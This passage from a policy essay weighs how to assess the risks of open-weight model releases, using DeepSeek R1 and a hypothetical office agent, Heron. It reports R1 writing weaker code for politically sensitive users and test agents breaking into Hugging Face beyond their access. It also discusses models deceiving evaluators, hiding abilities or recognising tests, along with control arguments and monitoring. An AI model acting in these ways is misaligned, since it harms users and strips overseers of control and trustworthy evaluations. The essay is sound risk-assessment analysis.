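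CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to sabotage anyone. It conjectures that training the model to respect the Communist Party's values may have given these words negative associations, which then spread to unrelated work. That would be a form of the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found in models trained on insecure code.

There are more ordinary explanations. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning, and a weaker form of the same tendency might lead to worse code. The training data might also contain worse code in texts that mention these places. Chance could account for some of the results too. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the rise from 19% to 27.2% amounts to about 20 more flawed ones, and with 121 combinations a few would look unusual by chance. But chance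 does not explain why the effect was strongest for topics that the Party considers sensitive. Researchers could narrow down the causes by repeating the test with equally obscure place names that have no political meaning.

Whatever the cause, the case shows how hard it is to assess harms that nobody has thought of. Many people expected R1 to avoid Chinese politics, but a list of threats drawn up in January 2025 probably wouldn't have included weaker passwords for Tibetan customers. Even a careful firm could have missed this, because the code usually looked finished.

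Because the weights were open, CrowdStrike's researchers could run the model without DeepSeek's service. They therefore knew that the refusals came from the weights and not from an outside filter, and they could read the reasoning that preceded each refusal. The open weights also helped to spread the flaw. A smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs had the same biases, often more extreme. This is unusually direct evidence for the accident route that Tse and colleagues describe, in which a flaw passes from one model into others built on it.

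### How investors, governments and rivals reacted

On January 27, a week after the release, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Investors feared that developers who could build strong models cheaply would buy fewer chips. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

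President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned its products from government devices. Much of the official concern was that personal data would reach servers in China, which does not happen when someone runs the downloaded model offline.

Rival developers responded differently to R1. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend and that the United States should tighten chip export controls. OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the model and said his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini on January 31, but Altman had announced on January 17, before R1's release, that outside safety testers had finished with it and that it would come out in about two weeks. R1 therefore cannot have cut that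 round of outside testing short, and it may not have changed the launch date either.

Some companies became more open after R1's release. Altman conceded at the end of January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and the company released gpt-oss in August. Baidu, a Chinese company that had long defended closed models, announced in February that it would open its next one. Both decisions fit the idea that one open release leads to others. But OpenAI and Baidu also had commercial reasons to win over programmers, and neither published what it would have done without R1.

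Not all later open models had an effect similar to R1's. According to CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads a month after its release as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. By that measure, gpt-oss, an American model released after R1, spread at least twice as fast as R1.

### Weights, method, price and app

DeepSeek released R1's weights, a detailed description of its training method, a cheap service and a free app at almost the same time. A closed release could have included the last three. An analyst who attributes all the consequences of the release to the open weights will therefore overstate the marginal risk of publishing the weights.

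The method was valuable in its own right, partly because it is simple. During training, R1 attempted each problem several times, and an automatic check gave each attempt a reward. The training then strengthened the attempts that scored above the group's average and weakened the rest, using

(reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

If one attempt in four is correct, the correct one gets a value of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. This method saves money because developers need neither worked solutions written by people nor a second large network to judge the attempts. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle, which they could have done from the paper alone.

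In one experiment in the paper, DeepSeek applied large-scale training of this kind directly to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which then solved 47.0% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size on examples prepared with R1, it solved 72.6%. This indicates that R1's outputs were much more useful to makers of small models than the training method was. DeepSeek's customers could collect those outputs without the weights, through its paid service, and the terms allowed them to train other models on the results.

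| Part of the release | What depended on it | Could a closed release have had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Offline use, modified versions of R1 itself, tests without DeepSeek's filters, copies that DeepSeek cannot update | No |
| Method | Small-scale reproductions and similar training at other companies | Yes |
| Low price | Pressure on rivals' prices, and many of the investors' doubts | Yes |
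| Free app | Popularity with the public, and much of the concern about personal data | Yes |

The clearest effect of releasing R1's weights is that others have modified the model. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons, and published the result. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. Neither project, whether removing restrictions or adding them, would have been possible through DeepSeek's service.

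The price advantage did not last. By September, NIST had found that GPT-5-mini, a closed model, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Early commentary had treated cost as the main news. The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in the same month as R1, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, cited the model in a late note as a sign that researchers were making reasoning cheaper, but did not mention that R1's weights were public.

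Two other releases help a little to separate the causes of the market reaction. DeepSeek had published V3 in December 2024 with open weights, a detailed paper and a strikingly low training cost, but share prices did not fall comparably. This suggests that open weights and low cost were not enough by themselves. On the same day as R1, Moonshot announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 and published its method but not its weights. It attracted far less attention, which suggests that a good method was not enough either. Both comparisons are imperfect, because V3 was weaker at reasoning and k1.5 did not have a hugely popular app.

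Even a perfect experiment might not show how much of the market reaction was due to DeepSeek's low cost and how much to its public weights. Investors may have taken the cost claims seriously only because outsiders could run the model and check how good it was. If the shock required both factors, removing either would have prevented most of it, and assigning half of the loss to each would be wrong.

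### What an assessment could foresee, measure and attribute

Assessors using the marginal risk method in January 2025 could have predicted several of these effects in general terms, without identifying a malicious user. Copies of R1 would run without DeepSeek's filters and would miss its updates. People would build other models on R1, which might inherit its flaws, and rivals would respond to the release. These predictions follow from properties of open release that Kapoor and colleagues had described a year earlier, or from older work on competition.

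These effects were measured only later, but some could have been measured before the release. Nobody could have measured the fall in Nvidia's shares, the growth in downloads or the number of derivatives in advance, but DeepSeek could have tested the model's behaviour as soon as it finished training. CAISI published its advice on hijacking tests in the month R1 was released, and a chess game against Stockfish takes very little to set up. DeepSeek could have run both tests while it still had the only copy of the model. CrowdStrike's test was equally feasible, but somebody first had to suspect that a customer's location might affect the quality of the code.

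Much of the most striking evidence about R1 cannot be attributed to its openness. Closed models cheated at chess more often than R1, some are as easy to hijack, and a cheap closed model might also have caused the market to fall. The effects that clearly depend on open weights are less dramatic: modified versions, offline use, independent tests of the bare model, and old copies that still contain whatever DeepSeek has since fixed. Researchers could measure the last of these by counting the operators who still run the January version of R1, but no published figure separates them from users of its successors.

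## Extending the method or adding separate ones

Misuse was the only kind of harm for which an analyst in January 2025 could have completed most of the six steps for R1. Analysts could rewrite the steps to cover other kinds of harm, or use a different tool for each kind. They could also put less effort into release decisions and more into helping society withstand whatever developers release. A hypothetical case makes these options easier to compare.

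Suppose a developer has trained Heron, an agent for office work. Heron finishes 62% of the tasks in a standard test, while its best open rival finishes 58% and closed models do better than both. In trials, Heron causes 0.9 serious accidents per 1,000 agents each month, compared with 1.0 for its open rivals. It is no better at hacking than those rivals, and the developer has found no sign of misalignment. Firms already run 50,000 agents on open models. The developer expects that if it publishes Heron's weights, firms will move 20,000 of these agents to Heron and add 10,000 new ones.

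### The six steps, revised

Some recent work on open weights still starts from attackers, including *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). An extended version of Kapoor and colleagues' method could start instead from the broader "threat sources" of Tse and colleagues, which include misaligned models and human error:

| Step | Revised task | Where judgement replaces evidence |
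|---|---|---|
| 1. Source of harm | Describe what could start the harm (an attacker, a careless operator, a misaligned model, a flaw in a shared base model) and trace the path to the damage | Choosing which sources to include, and imagining tendencies that nobody has seen |
| 2. Existing risk | Estimate the harm at several baselines: no release, a closed release of the same model, and the open models available on a fixed date | Estimating the effects of a closed release that may never happen |
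| 3. Existing defences | Count the defences that operators really use, leaving out any that need the developer to control the model | Guessing how careful self-hosting firms are |
| 4. Added risk | Estimate how often the model fails and how many people will run it, then add the increase to the total since the fixed date | Predicting growth in use, and deciding whether a state's gain in capability is a harm |
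| 5. Ease of defence | Estimate how quickly operators and possible victims could respond to a fault in copies that nobody can recall | Nearly everything, if the fault is still unknown |
| 6. Assumptions and review | List the assumptions, mark each figure as measured, estimated or judged, and set a review date | Deciding how much uncertainty to accept |

Heron's developer can use the revised steps to estimate accidents. After an open release, the 30,000 agents still on the old models would have 30 accidents a month and the 30,000 running on Heron would have 27, for a total of 57. If a closed service attracted 12,000 existing agents and 3,000 new ones, and the provider's monitoring prevented a third of Heron's accidents, the monthly total would be 47. Suppose also that there were 30 accidents a month at the start of the year.

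| Baseline | Accidents a month at the baseline | After the open release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 50 | 57 | 7 |
| Closed service | 47 | 57 | 10 |
| Open models available on January 1 | 30 | 57 | 27 |

An assessor who looked only at the first row might readily approve Heron. A regulator who had decided in January to tolerate an increase of at most 25 a month would find that Heron breaks the limit, although most of the increase came from earlier growth.

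These results depend heavily on the forecast of 10,000 new agents, which is a guess. With 2,000 new agents, accidents would stay almost level, and with 30,000 they would rise by 25 a month. The break-even point is about 2,200 new agents. Publishing the figure of 7 without this range would be misleading.

The first step also has to cover people who modify the model. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, so that ordinary users need no skill to run the unsafe version. A team could also remove a safeguard by accident. It might fine-tune Heron to work faster and, in the process, train it to stop asking before it deletes files. If that version became popular, thousands of firms could be running an agent whose accident rate nobody had measured.

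This is a good reason to have a review date. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the release threshold should change given the cumulative trend in capabilities. Heron's developer might promise a review after six months, or sooner if 20,000 new agents appear or a modified version overtakes the original. The review could not bring the weights back, but it could lead to a warning, a safer default in the agent software, or a decision to keep the next model closed.

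The extension works much less well for risks other than accidents. The analyst still has no probability to enter in the fourth step for misalignment, and has only a list of plausible reactions for competition and the spread to states. Putting everything on one form usefully exposes these gaps, but it also tempts people to add up the entries. A statement such as "Heron raises total risk by 4%" would combine measured accidents with guesses about foreign armies.

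### A separate tool for each kind of risk

Engineers have studied accidents for much longer than they have studied AI, and they usually begin with the hazards of a whole system. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from Nancy Leveson at MIT, the analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws who or what controls each part of the system, and then examines every command. A command can cause harm if it is not given, is given in the wrong circumstances, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. For each dangerous case, the analyst looks for causes and writes a rule that would prevent it.

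For Heron, the losses might include a firm's files and a stranger's server. The manager controls the agent software, which passes Heron's commands to the computer. A command to delete a folder is dangerous if no other copy exists or if Heron sends it before a backup has finished, and a command to stop is dangerous if it arrives too late. The analyst might conclude that the software should check for a second copy before any deletion and keep a stop button that works even when the model is busy. Tse and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment that calls for "due recognition" of human and organisational factors, which here means assuming that some managers approve every request without reading it.

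This analysis does not require an attacker or a comparison with other models. It is also useful for weights that nobody can recall, because many of the rules belong in the agent software, which its maker can still update. But Heron's developer cannot make anyone use that software, so the analysis can show how to run Heron with less danger but not that the copies in circulation are safe. It also gives no accident rate, so it complements the fourth step above rather than replacing it.

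Assessing misalignment calls for propensity tests with many trials. If Heron completed 6,000 realistic tasks without falsifying a log, the developer could be fairly confident that it falsifies logs in fewer than one in 2,000 such tasks. That conclusion would apply to the weights as released, in settings like the test, but not to models derived from them.

A safety case puts such results into an argument. Özcan and colleagues recommend the approach of the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a developer makes a precise safety claim and supports it with evidence and explicit reasoning. A reader can then see which piece of evidence the claim depends on. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument, and three of them show how much an open release changes:

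- Inability: the model is too weak to cause the harm. This can hold for open weights, but only if the model stays too weak after fine-tuning and with better tools.
- Control: monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it tried. The developer loses this argument on publication, because each operator decides what to monitor.
- Trustworthiness: the model would not try. The developer would need to show that this survives other people's training, which nobody knows how to do.

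Heron's developer could probably make a decent inability argument about seizing control of a power grid, but not about deleting a firm's backups or attacking a poorly protected server. As models improve, the inability argument fails for more and more harms, and developers have little to replace it with once the weights are public.

Assessing structural effects requires forecasts or scenarios. A forecaster might estimate the chance that two named rivals will publish a comparable model within 90 days if Heron is released, and the chance if it isn't. The difference between the two is the estimated effect of the release. People only learn what happened in one of the two cases, so they can't score that difference directly, but they can check over many releases whether a forecaster's answers tend to be right. In scenario work, a group might imagine that a government adopts Heron for border surveillance,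 or that a large rival cuts its testing short, and ask who would notice and what they could do. This gives no probabilities. Neither tool could establish that Heron's weights are safe to publish, but both can help other people prepare if the work is done before the release.

Technical research could strengthen some of these tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 problems in five areas: choosing training data, training that resists tampering, tests that tamper with the model, staged release, and tracing modified versions. The first three areas mostly concern people who alter a model for harmful purposes. Tracing would also help with accidents, since a developer who finds a fault could warn the people running affected versions.

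One finding in the paper is discouraging for misalignment. Removing whole scientific fields from the training data seems to keep a model ignorant of them, although OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss did not work. Removing examples of bad behaviour has a much less durable effect on simple propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. The most durable known protection for open weights therefore works best on dangerous knowledge, which is mainly a misuse problem.

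Developers would also have to use the tools. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches that account for open release, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. A regulator who asked for a hazard analysis, a safety case and a set of forecasts might get documents of very uneven quality, so it may be better to start with the basic tests that most developers still skip.

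### Absolute thresholds and tiered release

An absolute threshold sets a limit on harm regardless of what other models can do. Anthropic has proposed one to American lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the proposal would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

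Such a limit avoids the problem of many small increases, and it covers harm that nobody intends. But a regulator also needs to specify a probability, because almost any capable agent has some tiny chance of contributing to a billion-dollar accident. The phrase about the developer's control is hard to apply to open weights, because anyone who downloads a model has already taken it out of its developer's control. Lawmakers would have to say whether they mean control by the developer or by any human.

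Heron's ordinary accidents would fall far short of the $1 billion threshold. If Heron crossed it some other way, its open rivals would probably be very close to the threshold too, and blocking Heron alone would prevent little harm. This is the main argument for keeping a marginal comparison alongside an absolute limit. Without the comparison, the regulator could not tell a ban that protects people from one that only favours models already in circulation. But a regulator who always accepted the similar risk from rivals as a reason not to block a model would never enforce the threshold.

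Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which a developer opens a model only as far as it has demonstrated the model's safety. Most models could stay fully open. Credentialed researchers could download the weights of a riskier model that is valuable to science through a verified-access programme, like those for medical data at the UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier.

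Tse and colleagues similarly sort models into three zones. A green model gets a full release, a yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, and a red model is not released. Yellow is the hardest zone for open weights because the usual safeguards, such as checking customers' identities and filtering their requests, stop working when people can download the model.

Tiers suit Heron well. The developer could offer it as a service for three months before deciding whether to release the weights, which is the only step it couldn't reverse. With 15,000 agents and the expected accident rate, there would be about 27 accidents in that time, enough to notice if the true rate were twice as high. The developer would also learn whether customers were replacing older agents or adding new ones, which was the biggest guess in the assessment.

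A trial can miss some risks because a service's customers may be more careful than people who self-host, and three months is too short to expose a rare shared flaw. Verified access also depends on every recipient keeping the weights secret, since a single leak could make them available to anyone.

### Relying on society's resilience

Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the marginal-risk method, has since put more emphasis on what happens outside the companies that develop AI. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and slower systemic harms in turn, without comparing a release with its baseline, which Kapoor's earlier paper had required.

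They expect ordinary incentives and sector-by-sector regulation to handle most accidents. They apply the same reasoning to arms races, citing self-driving cars, where Waymo took a cautious approach and outlasted less careful competitors. On misalignment, they doubt that anyone would put an AI system in charge of something important before it had proved reliable in less important work. They also consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks, and say that many defences against misuse would also work against a misaligned system.

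Their policy is resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose trying to stop the spread of AI, partly because limits are hard to enforce and partly because limits leave society dependent on a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They prefer measures that would help no matter how AI develops, such as better protection for computer systems and more public information about incidents.

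They would probably see little reason to withhold Heron. If 40 of the 57 monthly accidents after its release are deletions, and half of the firms have a working offline backup, 20 firms lose files for good each month. If four-fifths had backups, only 8 would. That would prevent 12 permanent losses a month, whereas withholding Heron would prevent 7 accidents of any kind. Backups also protect firms against deletions by every other model, including those already downloaded, which is a great advantage because nobody can recall released weights.

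But backups do not help a stranger whose server a runaway agent has attacked, and the people who need to pay for a defence may not benefit from the release. Resilience also varies a lot between societies. Under Tse and colleagues' thresholds, the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one, and a developer that publishes weights cannot choose which of them will use the model.

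In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project dispute the premise that adoption is slow. They argue that people already use AI in high-stakes work, including medicine, without waiting for formal approval. They also expect AI to improve much faster and further than Narayanan and Kapoor do. If they are right, defences that take years to build will arrive too late.

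Later events support the critics on one point. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face even though nobody had put them in charge of anything there, so a system can do damage without first earning people's trust. But the same incident supports resilience, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had worked out what was going on. Resilience looks well worth the effort in a case like Heron's lost files. The disagreement matters most for harms that are too fast or too large for anyone to recover from.

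### How the law treats unintended harm

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models if these pose a risk of large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk". An open licence does not remove those duties. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and companies that sign it agree to assess loss of control along with cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code takes into account that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release and emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand.

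Anyone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A firm that fine-tunes Heron on its own invoices would almost certainly not meet that threshold, so these rules would not require anyone to retest the fine-tuned model. Heron itself may not be capable enough for the extra duties to apply.

European law is less clear about who pays for damage. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. One difficulty is dividing responsibility among the many companies that may have handled a model.

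China's approach addresses the behaviour of models more directly. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September by the national standards committee TC260, includes preventing loss of control among its main principles. It warns that models may acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It criticises both closed and open models, because outsiders cannot easily audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, while users can remove those of open models and no one can repair every copy. This is close to a comparison of open and closed release for a risk other than misuse, although the framework does not quantify it. The framework is guidance, not binding law, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), though regulators may use it as a yardstick.

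In the United States, the most relevant proposal is a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the halt as a power for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A halt could stop a release or shut down a service, but it could not switch off downloaded copies.

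Liability for unintended actions fits accidents well, because a victim would not have to find an attacker. It also works after an irreversible release, since a court can order a developer to pay even if the developer can no longer fix anything. Open weights make it hard to decide how far liability should extend. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, has drafted two model bills for American states that set quite different limits. One makes a developer that publishes weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or derivative. The other applies ordinary product-liability law and exempts the developer if a third party has substantially altered the model.

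Suppose a derivative of Heron attacks a hospital's network and causes a catastrophe. Under the five-year rule, Heron's developer would have to pay if the harm was reasonably foreseeable, even though it never saw the derivative. That liability might persuade the developer to keep Heron closed. Under the product-liability bill, the developer might avoid liability by showing that the fine-tuning was substantial, leaving the victims to pursue a small firm with little money. Neither rule is obviously right. The five-year rule also covers only catastrophes, so it would not help a firm that lost only its own files.

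### When nobody can test for a danger

Each of these approaches can block useful releases if people demand proof that nobody can supply. Heron would save thousands of firms some tedious work, and its accident rate is lower than its rivals'. A rule requiring proof that it has no hidden misalignment would keep it closed indefinitely, because no existing test could establish that.

Opponents of AI laws have made this complaint for years. When California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill, LawAI warned that vague standards could substantially inhibit open-source development, although it thought the bill's safeguards were valuable. Project DisCo, a site that presents the technology industry's view, criticised a version of New York's RAISE Act for requiring safeguards against other people's speculative uses of a model without criteria for judging whether those safeguards were adequate. The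 problem is real, although the industry has an obvious interest in raising it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in one blueprint for federal rules, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the European legal principle of proportionality, a regulator may require an evaluation only if it is suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable evaluation reveals something meaningful about the risk, a necessary one has no equally good but less burdensome alternative, and a balanced one has burdens that do not clearly outweigh its benefits. A requirement to run Heron through several thousand realistic office tasks would probably meet all three conditions. A requirement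 to rule out every hidden tendency would fail, because no test could do that.

Mougan and colleagues also suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to resource-intensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. In their example, a tester first shows a model the lines of code that contain a flaw. If the model can't exploit the flaw with that help, it is very unlikely to manage a real attack, so the tester can stop. This works for capabilities, but it is risky for propensities, because a model may recognise a simple scenario as a test. Checking for misalignment may therefore require a resource-intensive test from the start.

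The quality of the test largely determines whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that holding Heron back for six months costs its users $30 million, that there is a 1% chance it has a dangerous hidden flaw, and that six months of testing would find such a flaw 10% of the time. The delay then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $30 billion. If the test could find the flaw half the time, the threshold would fall to $6 billion. Research on better tests reduces how much users lose for the same protection, which is a good reason to fund it even for people who want more models released.

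The same arithmetic can also justify caution. A flaw in a far more capable agent might well cost more than $30 billion, and nobody could undo the release. Mougan and colleagues note that the precautionary principle is also binding in EU law, and that the option of testing until confidence is adequate should carry considerable weight. For Heron, whose likely harms are small and mostly recoverable, it seems reasonable to record an untestable concern as an assumption, give it a review date and proceed in stages. A developer whose model could cause a catastrophe would need a better reason to release it than the lack of a test for the concern.
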